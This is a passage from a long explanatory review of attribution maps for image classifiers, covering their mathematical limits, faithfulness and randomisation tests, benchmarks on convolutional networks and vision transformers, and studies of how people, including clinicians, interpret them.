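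With two inputs, someone could resolve this by comparing the sum of the scores with the total change from the baseline. In the first network, the scores add up to 2 but the class score changes by only 1. In a photograph with 50,176 pixels, such a mismatch shows that some pixels depend on each other, but not which ones.

The missing quantity is the interaction, which is how much the effect of one input depends on the presence of the other:

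I₁₂ = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

| Class score | Integrated gradients | Removing one part at a time | Effect of each part alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (½, ½) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | (½, ½) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | −1 |

A positive interaction means the parts need each other, and a negative one means they duplicate each other. In each row, the two separate effects and the interaction add up to 1. Integrated gradients here give each part its own effect plus half the interaction, so the three maps look the same.

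Each interaction score belongs to a pair of elements, so the scores don't form a map with the input's shape. A 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells, and an image of 50,176 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. A program can draw the scores for one element at a time by colouring every other element according to its interaction with the chosen one. Pairwise scores can also miss interactions among three or more elements. If a network computes x₁x₂x₃, no two of the inputs have any effect while the third is 0, so every pairwise interaction measured from a baseline of zeros is 0.

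*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead. It proves that separate scores fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed on them. For the first network, one group containing the ear and the muzzle, with a score of 1, would describe the computation well. Groups also keep their positions, so a program can draw each one as a mask over the photograph. However, a person or an algorithm has to choose the groups, and there are far more possible groups than pairs.

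### Where but not what

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected that an attribution map shows where a network gets its information but not how the network uses it. High scores on a dog's ear could come from the ear's shape, its colour, the texture of the fur or the edge against the background. These features are all in the same place, so the map would look the same whichever one the network used.

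*Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, gives an example. A map might highlight the T-wave, a bump that follows the main spike of each heartbeat. The network could be using the T-wave's height, its shape, or the QT interval, which ends where the T-wave ends. A cardiologist would interpret each of these differently.

The map also doesn't show what role an element plays. Suppose a classifier has to detect a bright object under changing light. One patch of the photograph has the object's brightness plus the light, and a background patch has only the light. The classifier recovers the object's brightness by subtracting the second from the first, f(x) = x₁ − x₂. If the object contributes 3 and the light 2, the patches have values 5 and 2, the class score is 3, and gradient × input gives (5, −2).

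The background patch has a substantial score, but you couldn't tell from that patch alone whether the object was present. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the gradient, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, LIME and Shapley values among the methods that give suppressors nonzero scores. Such a score makes sense if the map is meant to show what the network uses, because the network does use the background. But it would be wrong to read the −2 as meaning that the background contained evidence against the object.

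### Maps of named concepts

Concept-based maps are a reply to Rudin's objection. Kim and colleagues' method returned a number for a concept such as stripes but no location. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines concepts and locations by drawing a map for each named concept in an image.

Elisha and colleagues first had a language model, GPT-4o, list visible attributes, or concepts, for each class, such as a yellow beak for a hornbill. A segmentation model then outlined these concepts in photographs. They kept the concepts that appeared in at least 15% of a class's images and overlapped enough with the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which most image classifiers train.

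To find out how a network represents yellow beaks, researchers averaged the activations of its last convolutional layer over 100 outlined beaks and over 100 outlines of other concepts. The difference between the two averages gives one weight per feature map. Summing the feature maps with these weights, as CAM does with class weights, produces a coarse map of where the network detects a yellow beak.

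This map does not depend on the class score yet, so they multiply it by the scores from relevance propagation. To weight each concept, they black out its region and measure the relative fall in the class probability. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a weight of one third. The final map is the weighted sum of the concept maps, which a viewer can also look at separately.

People matched a highlighted region to the right concept 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier concept methods. The comparison did not include ordinary attribution maps.

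ConEx has a serious drawback for finding shortcuts, because it would probably have no concept for a cue such as a photographer's watermark. A language model would not normally list a watermark as an attribute of "horse", and the watermark need not overlap the horse. A map assembled from manes and hooves could therefore make a classifier that relies on the watermark look sound. Elisha and colleagues, however, count the exclusion of such spurious cues as an advantage.

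ConEx's located maps also work only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, it can rank the concepts that matter for a class but can't show where they are in a photograph.

### What nobody can infer from complete attributions

People often use a map to predict how a small change to the input would affect the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many popular methods, these predictions can be no better than guessing.

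One input is enough to see why. Suppose the input is t = 1 and the baseline is 0. With a single input, completeness requires its attribution to be f(1) − f(0), whatever the method. Consider three class scores:

| Class score up to t = 0.5 | Class score from t = 0.5 | Attribution at t = 1 | Effect of a small increase at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | 1 | Rises |
| 3t | 2 − t | 1 | Falls |
| 2t | 1 | 1 | None |

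All three have the same attribution, so a positive attribution does not guarantee that increasing the input raises the class score. An input that would raise the score if increased also does not always have a positive attribution. For example, if the class score is −t up to t = 0.5 and t − 1 after that, the attribution at t = 1 is 0, although a small increase in t would raise the score.

Suppose someone uses a rule, possibly a random one, to decide from the attribution alone whether the class score is rising or falling. The first two cases both have an attribution of 1, so the rule gives "falling" with the same probability q in both. It is then right with probability q in the falling case and 1 − q in the rising case. These two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip.

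The theorem extends this argument to models with many inputs. It relies on three assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients meet both conditions, and so does SHAP, a method based on Shapley's averaging rule.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. A black image usually does.
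- The possible models include ones that combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks can do this.

Under these assumptions, if a rule uses only the attributions to tell any two kinds of local behaviour apart, its worst-case probabilities of being correct for each kind add up to at most 1.

The theorem rules out using an integrated-gradients contribution to predict the effect of the next small change in the input. It does not show that integrated gradients are wrong as contributions, since in the falling case, moving the input from 0 to 1 did raise the class score by 1. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which by definition measures the effect of a small enough change.

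The result also concerns the worst case, and trained networks might rarely behave like the falling example. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for a family of simple polynomials, with a suitable baseline and a randomly drawn coefficient, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images. For 20 test examples, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and how much it varied.

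SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these effects little better than chance. The gradient and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images no method was clearly better than chance. The image result is weak evidence against maps as people normally use them, because the experiment altered single pixels. Slightly changing one pixel hardly affects most classifiers, and viewers usually draw conclusions about whole regions.

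Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about small input changes by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. This method is direct, though the user has to decide which changes to try. *Sum-of-Parts* criticizes their theorem for offering no clear way forward, but that criticism is fair only with respect to attribution methods.

### Randomising the network

Researchers can also test whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues did this by replacing trained weights with random ones, and they could still see a bird's outline in several maps. They tested a large photograph classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

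The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation, and those that combine it with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even after all the weights were random. Such maps can't help a developer find a fault in the weights, since they would look nearly the same with any weights.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. The gradient maps again changed a lot. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input changed too, especially in their signs, but the digit remained clearly visible in them.

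Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that barely changed with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no classifier, but its output looks much like some attribution maps. The researchers explained the resemblance using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. In a uniform area, this pattern is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same too. At an edge, the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

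An earlier workshop version of this research, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), made the stronger claim that random and trained networks produce similar maps, both by eye and by measurement. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that, for integrated gradients, this similarity came from how the researchers had processed the scores.

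One cause was the black background of the digit images. About 80% of the pixels were black, so with a black baseline their attribution was 0 whatever the network's weights. Even if only half the positions in two lists are shared zeros and the other values are random, the lists' rank correlation is above 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the maps of the trained and the randomised network fell to about 0.4.

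The other cause was that the researchers had dropped the signs. In the 2 × 2 example, the pixels are (0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0), and gradient × input gives them scores of (1.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0). With an arbitrary gradient of (−1.5, 0.8, −1, 2), the scores would be (−1.2, 0.4, −0.2, 0). By magnitude, the pixels have the same order in both maps, because multiplying by the input tends to give brighter pixels larger scores whatever the gradient. With the signs kept, the highest-scoring pixel in the first map is the lowest in the second.

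When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to 0.0. When they drew positive and negative scores separately, whole strokes of a digit had the same sign for the trained network, while the randomised networks gave broken patterns. The sum of the scores approached 0 as they randomised more layers, but rescaling each picture to its own range hid this.

The longer 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues also reports the near-zero correlation of signed scores, so the remaining concern is that viewers might mistake the visible bird or digit for a real explanation. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that researchers needed to study how people interpret such pictures, and stressed that they had not shown the maps to be trustworthy. Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence, because a method that turned the weights into random noise would also pass.

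### Tiny changes and retrained networks

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou argued in 2017 that attribution maps are fragile. An imperceptible change to an image can alter its map considerably without changing the network's prediction.

The 2 × 2 example shows how this happens with the plain gradient. Its ReLU is on when 2x₁ + x₂ is more than 1. If the first two pixels are 0.49 and 0.03, the sum is 1.01 and their derivatives are 2 and 1. If the first pixel darkens to 0.48, the sum is 0.99, the unit switches off and both derivatives become 0, though the class score has changed by only 0.01. Both gradients are correct, since the class score responds differently on the two sides of the switch. But a viewer who saw only one of the maps would get a poor idea of how the network treats images like this one.

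Integrated gradients are steadier here because the unit is on for only the last 1% of the path from black. Its contributions to the scores total about 0.01 before the change and 0 after it. SmoothGrad, a common remedy for the gradient's instability, averages the gradients of many copies of the image with random noise added, so the result describes the network's behaviour in a small neighbourhood instead of at one image. Stability alone doesn't make a map good, since a map that gave every pixel the same score for every image would be perfectly stable.

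Maps can also differ between networks that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?* reports that networks trained on the same electrocardiograms from different random starting points produced maps with an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter. Each map may still accurately reflect its own network, because several combinations of signs can lead to the same diagnosis. But a researcher who hopes to discover a new sign of disease should compare maps from several networks before relying on one.

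### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes an image's pixels in order, from highest score to lowest, and plots the class probability as they are removed. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. A larger area is better in this test because the probability should rise quickly.

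The dog example shows that these areas depend on the network as well as the map. All three networks have the integrated gradients map (½, ½). Removing one part and then the other gives these class scores:

| Class score | During deletion | Deletion area | During insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1, ½, 0 | 0.5 | 0, ½, 1 | 0.5 |
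| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 |

The network that needs both parts does best on deletion and worst on insertion, and the network that needs only one does the reverse. Removing the parts in a different order would change nothing, because they are interchangeable. The areas are therefore useful for comparing maps of the same network on the same images, but a single area doesn't show how good a map is.

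On ImageNet photographs and the network ResNet-50, Elisha and colleagues report the following areas, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 11.54 | 49.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.74 | 54.81 |
| Integrated iterated attributions | 9.53 | 58.03 |
| ConEx | 8.49 | 59.11 |

Integrated gradients did better than Grad-CAM on deletion but clearly worse on insertion. A likely reason is that its high scores are scattered. Removing scattered pixels disturbs the whole photograph, while adding them to an empty one doesn't at first produce a recognisable object. ConEx did best on both tests, though its lead over integrated iterated attributions, an earlier method from the same group, was small. ConEx also has some advantage on deletion because it already weights each concept by how much blacking out its region lowers the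 probability.

Like occlusion, both tests produce images that differ from normal training data, so the probability may change for that reason alone. Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests, replacing the removed pixels with black, two kinds of random noise, blur and patches from other photographs. The differences between methods changed by less than 2%, so the result is unlikely to depend on one particular filling, but none of these fillings produces a natural photograph.

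FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-drawn birds, needs no patches because its program can redraw a bird without its beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail. One of its measures compares each part's importance in the map with how much the class score falls when that part is missing. The measure averages the rank correlation ρ between the two over the images and converts it to a score of ½ + ρ/2, so 0.5 means no correlation on average and 1 means the rankings match in every image.

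ConEx, with the five bird parts as its concepts, scored 0.64, and the best of the five other methods scored 0.61. These scores correspond to average correlations of only 0.28 and 0.22. So even the best method's maps were a poor guide to which part of a bird mattered most, although there were only five parts to rank.

### The same tests on newer networks

Researchers did most of this testing on convolutional networks. In the preprint *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven vision transformers of different designs. They explained each network's predicted class for the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

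They first ranked the methods for each network by how often a map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, one of the newer transformers, it was 0.17. A good result on ResNet-50 is therefore a poor reason to choose a method for a transformer.

The box covers 59% of the average photograph, so a random point often falls inside it. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of the map that fell within the object's exact outline. In the table, the first number is how often the map's highest point was in the box, and the second is the share of the map on the object. VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy gradients that SmoothGrad averages, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with more complicated weights.

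| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| Random | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

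Grad-CAM did well on most of the networks but failed on EfficientViT-B2, where the highest point of its map fell inside the box less often than a random point did. Every cell of this network's last grid can use information from the whole image, and Nishankar and colleagues found that the grid's values varied much less from place to place than those in another transformer. One would expect this failure if a cell no longer represents the pixels underneath it.

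Stability also depended on the network. Grad-CAM++ was among the most stable methods on ResNet-50 and the least stable on ViT-B/16. Its weights involve dividing by a number that can come close to 0 on ViT-B/16, so a few images produced enormous changes. Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another, which was also tested on a different sample of images, so a method's name alone isn't enough to reproduce such a figure.

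The networks differ in size as well as design, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two. A more basic limitation is that both measures test plausibility, not faithfulness. If a transformer relied on the background more than ResNet-50 did, a faithful map of the transformer would score worse. Rao and colleagues had avoided this problem by controlling which photograph could affect the class score.

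Nishankar and colleagues measured faithfulness by altering 20 small sets of input elements in each image and correlating the total attribution of each set with the change in the output. The average correlations for all methods and networks lay between −0.07 and 0.09. Correlations for single images varied by about 0.23, as expected from chance alone with 20 measurements. The test could not distinguish the methods, but they limit this conclusion to the settings they used.

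The benchmark also replaced all attributions with their absolute values before scoring the maps, a step that Sundararajan and Taly had criticised eight years earlier. If two pixels have integrated gradients of 0.5 and −0.5, resetting both to the baseline should have roughly no net effect on the output, but their absolute values add up to 1. The test would then count the small change in output against the map, even though the original scores had predicted it. This can't explain all the low correlations, because Grad-CAM's maps have no negative scores and did no better. But the benchmark did not test the signed scores of integrated gradients, which are the ones that satisfy completeness.

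## What people learn about a model from its maps

Tests of faithfulness compare a map with its network and need no viewers, so a map could pass them all even if people learn nothing from it. Studies of viewers variously measure whether people like a map, whether it helps them predict what the network will do, whether they notice the network's errors, and whether they make better decisions with the map than without it. A good result on one measure is weak evidence about the others. For example, a doctor can find a heatmap clear and convincing and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

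### Liking a map and predicting with it

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, measured how much people liked the maps and how well they could predict the model's behaviour. They analysed answers from 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology. Each person saw one kind of map, made with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. The maps explained ResNet-50's predictions for 12 ImageNet classes.

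For each class, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class's images the network classified correctly. From six more photographs, they then picked the ones they thought the network would get right. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction on scales from 1 to 5.

Ratings of trust and satisfaction hardly differed between the three maps, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Average satisfaction was 3.98 with Grad-CAM and differed from that by about 0.1 with the other two. People's predictions, however, were more accurate with Grad-CAM. Their estimates of class accuracy were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, and the error was 2.2 points larger with guided backpropagation and 3.2 points larger with LIME. On the six photographs, people were wrong 37% of the time with Grad-CAM and about 40% with LIME, while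 random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

So asking people which map they trusted would not have revealed which one helped them most. Mathematical metrics would not have revealed it either. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven, including the deletion test and the share of the map inside a box around the object, but it was not the most helpful map. Those two metrics were also the only ones for which every significant link with people's estimates went in the expected direction. Better scores on some of the others went with worse estimates. These links are uncertain, because they come from only 12 classes and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes.

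Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits in which faithfulness matters most. This is hard to accept, because Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly change when all the network's weights are randomized.

Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from how the researchers drew the maps. They laid the Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph and the LIME maps over a faint one, and they showed the guided backpropagation maps with no photograph underneath. However, every group also saw the original photographs above the maps.

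A larger limitation is that the study had no group without maps, so it can show that Grad-CAM helped more than LIME, but not that either helped. People can often tell when an object in a photograph is hard to recognise, for instance because it is small or half hidden, and they might have predicted the network's errors equally well from the photographs alone.

### Prediction with and without maps

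Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar photographs and the network's outputs for them. Half the participants also saw relevance propagation maps of these examples, and the other half saw no maps. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, so the maps could help only if participants learned something general about the network from them.

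People who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Showing the network's class scores had no significant effect. Neither the maps nor the scores changed how confident people were.

Even 60.7% is low for this set of photographs. The network found the animal in six of them, missed it in four and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other four. Someone who always answered "yes, it will recognise one" would have been right on 10 of the 14, or 71%. But the participants didn't know this mix. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, when it was correct in only 42.9%.

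The maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9% of the features named by people with maps were things a map can mark, such as ears, legs and outlines. Without maps, the share was 54.6%, and people mentioned background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps might lead people to overlook properties such as contrast and lighting, which affect the class score but have no particular location. They also found that maps for missed animals usually highlighted very little, so viewers could not use them to learn what the network had failed to find.

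Kares and colleagues summarise two further studies, both from 2022. Colin and co-workers found that Grad-CAM helped people predict the answers of only one of the three classifiers they tested. In the other study, HIVE, people who used Grad-CAM predicted a network's answers better than chance. This is a weaker result than beating a group without maps, because people may be able to beat chance from the photographs alone.

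### Judging whether the network is right

In practice, people more often need to decide whether to believe a prediction. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 people recruited online. Each participant saw photographs with ResNet-34's predicted label and confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. One set of photographs covered all of ImageNet, and the other contained only dogs of 120 breeds.

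Some participants saw no visual aid, and the others saw one of four kinds. Two were attribution maps, made with Grad-CAM and with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high. The third was a heatmap from a program trained to mark the most eye-catching object in a photograph. This heatmap did not depend on the classifier or the label it gave. The fourth was the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class.

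The table gives the percentage of correct judgements. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third contained small changes made to fool the network.

| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Confidence and a heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
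| Confidence and three similar photographs | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made almost no difference, and the three heatmaps did not differ significantly from one another. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar photographs than with confidence alone.

The heatmaps look more useful in a second analysis, which left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how common such cases are in the original collection. On ImageNet, accepting every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.79% of the time, and people who saw only the confidence were right 84.79%. People with heatmaps did better, with a best result of 88.77%. But the heatmap that ignored the classifier also produced a gain, so the improvement isn't good evidence that people had learned how the classifier worked.

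One possible explanation is that heatmaps make people more willing to accept a label. ResNet-34 labels about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so correct labels carry most of the weight in this analysis, and accepting more of them would raise the total. On dogs, the simple confidence rule did better than people who saw confidence scores, with or without heatmaps.

### What clinicians think of overlays

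Doctors could be better able to use a map, because they know what the relevant parts of an image look like. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical images. Thirty-seven of the studies used attribution maps or similar scores. Explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly.

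These studies are mostly small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood the explanations. A high rating for clarity may therefore reflect how well clinicians feel they understand an explanation more than how well they actually do.

Other clinicians dislike the maps. Seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, complained that the highlights were too broad and sometimes in the wrong place. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. Distrust is appropriate if the model relies on the wrong places, so their reaction doesn't necessarily mean the maps failed. In *Co-Annotator* (2026), a test of visual guidance for an eye disease,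 trainee doctors asked for heatmaps reduced to two or three points, with a reason for each.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students about explanations for chest X-rays. On a scale from 1 to 5, heatmaps scored 2.73 for understandability, lower than no explanation (3.24). A plain box around the suspected disease scored 3.67, and a box with a written report scored 4.18. Participants also thought heatmaps slowed them down.

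The box marks where the disease is supposed to be, which is what a doctor needs for a diagnosis, but an attribution map marks what affected the class score, which can include places with no disease.

### Whether overlays change diagnoses

To test whether a map improves diagnosis, researchers must separate its effect from that of the AI's prediction. One experiment in the review did this with 35 neurosurgeons and 25 brain scans. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% on their own and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but the gain was not significant. When the maps led surgeons to change a decision, the new decision was wrong 31% of the time.

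Results from real clinics are mixed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 45 physicians in one emergency department received AI predictions with Grad-CAM overlays for chest X-rays. They did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate. Another study, at three medical centres, reported better diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues count only four studies at this stage, so a difference in specialty or in how the system presented its results could easily explain the disagreement.

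A comparison without a proper control can make maps look more helpful than they are. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists judged 912 CT images, always without Grad-CAM maps first and then with them. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once by then, which could explain the faster reading and some of the gain in accuracy.

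In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found that a heatmap could lower accuracy. They showed X-rays of arms and hands to 40 radiographers and 54 students, who judged whether each image showed an abnormality. Participants answered first without help, then after seeing a heatmap, and again after learning the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The researchers deliberately used an AI that performed poorly on these images, diagnosing only 12 of 21 examinations correctly.

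| Examinations | Correct before any help (%) | After the heatmap (%) | After the AI's diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| AI wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Abnormality present | 62.7 | 58.5 | 70.3 |
| No abnormality | 47.8 | 48.6 | 53.4 |

The drop in accuracy after the heatmap was significant for examinations with an abnormality. It was largest among students, whose accuracy on these examinations fell from 63.3% to 50.7%. Students also reported changing their minds after a heatmap more often than radiographers did (23.5% against 14.3%). When the AI was correct, the heatmap made no difference on average, and all the improvement in accuracy came after the AI's diagnosis.

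The order of the steps may explain part of this. Participants saw the heatmap before they knew which diagnosis it belonged to, so they had to guess whether a bright patch on a wrist supported "abnormal" or "normal". Many participants also viewed the X-rays on a phone, and their accuracy was close to chance from the start. The result is a reason to avoid unlabelled heatmaps, but it is weaker evidence about maps shown with a stated diagnosis.

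### When the AI is wrong

A wrong AI suggestion can strongly influence doctors even without a map. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence.

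One hope is that attribution maps will reduce automation bias by exposing a model's bad reasoning. Ud Din and colleagues describe the largest relevant experiment they found, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical scores made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The experimenters designed these explanations by hand, so the result shows how doctors respond to highlighted regions, not the quality of any attribution method. A more faithful method would not solve the problem if doctors ignore what the highlights could tell them. An eye-tracking study found that physicians spent no more time looking at such explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

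In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to maps of where the tumour was. Their diagnoses were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest version. In a smaller study, ten clinicians followed the AI on 86% of cases, including ones that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

Wagner and Schlippe found that, averaged over all kinds of explanation, half of their participants trusted wrong diagnoses, and that false diagnoses were most common with heatmaps. But the study used only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis for each kind of explanation. The X-ray in the incorrect heatmap case may have been harder to judge, so this ranking is weak evidence against heatmaps.

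Some designs make doctors compare alternatives instead of looking at one highlighted region. In one study of 16 clinicians, showing similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Another study, which gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, found more appropriate trust and better accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues consider these methods more promising than heatmaps. The studies are too small to settle this, and the largest comparison that favoured an example-based method tested 118 non-experts.

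### A highlight on the right object

People most often misread a map by treating a highlight on the right object as evidence that the network reasoned correctly, or even that its answer is correct. The dog photographs used by Nguyen and colleagues show why the highlight doesn't establish that the answer is correct. They had removed every ordinary photograph that the network mistook for something other than a dog, so each wrong label on the remaining ones was another breed. A network that confuses two breeds probably still bases its label on the dog, so its map would highlight the dog whether the label was right or wrong.

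A map that highlights the right object can add little evidence that the network's label is correct. Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 dog photographs correctly. Its map falls on the dog in 760 of the 800 correctly labeled photographs (95%) and 180 of the 200 wrongly labeled ones (90%). When a viewer sees the map fall on the dog, the chance that the label is correct is 760/940, or about 81%, up from 80% before the viewer saw the map.

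A map that misses the dog is more informative here. There would be 40 such maps for correct labels and 20 for wrong ones, so the chance of a correct label would fall to 67%. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, a study of ultrasound images, advised radiologists that predictions might be unreliable when the heatmap focused beyond the tumour's edges. That advice is sensible if such maps are more common among wrong predictions, but it doesn't justify trusting a prediction whenever the heatmap's focus stays inside the tumour.

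A well-placed highlight also does not show that the network reasoned correctly. The heatmap that ignored the classifier was designed to mark the main object, so it could look convincing without containing information about the classifier's reasoning. A real attribution map that highlights a dog does depend on the network, but the network could still have used a collar instead of the shape of the head.

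Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and explain away the rest, makes this misreading harder to avoid. A doctor may take a bright patch on the bone as support if they suspect a fracture, but dismiss the same patch as noise if they think the bone is healthy. This differs from automation bias because the doctor is following their own opinion rather than the model's output. Researchers could measure confirmation bias by recording doctors' first opinions, showing the same map to doctors who disagree with each other, and checking whether each side takes the map as support for its own view.

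### Shortcuts that people found

Maps have nevertheless helped people find shortcuts in models, usually by highlighting something that clearly isn't the object. The watermark in the horse photographs is the best-known case, and the notch at the edge of a retina photograph may be another.

In another example from Alqaraawi and colleagues, a network correctly labelled a photograph "train", but the map highlighted the rails. The network gave the same label to a photograph without a train, and that map highlighted lines that looked like rails. The second photograph makes it more convincing that the network depends on rails, because rails and trains usually appear together and only a picture that separates them can show which one the network needs. But two photographs chosen as examples are not enough to establish how the network treats trains in general.

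Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would recognise a deliberately planted shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Participants judged whether they trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, and again after seeing LIME explanations of those predictions. Their trust rightly fell, since the classifier was relying on the snow.

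This is one of the clearest cases of maps helping human viewers, but the task was unusually easy because there were only two classes and the shortcut covered a large, recognisable part of the picture.

People can also think a map shows a shortcut that the network never learned. A developer who suspected a watermark shortcut could easily have taken any of Clark and colleagues' maps as proof, even those for networks trained without watermarks. A better test is to add the watermark to photographs of other classes, remove it from the photographs that had it, and check whether the predictions change.
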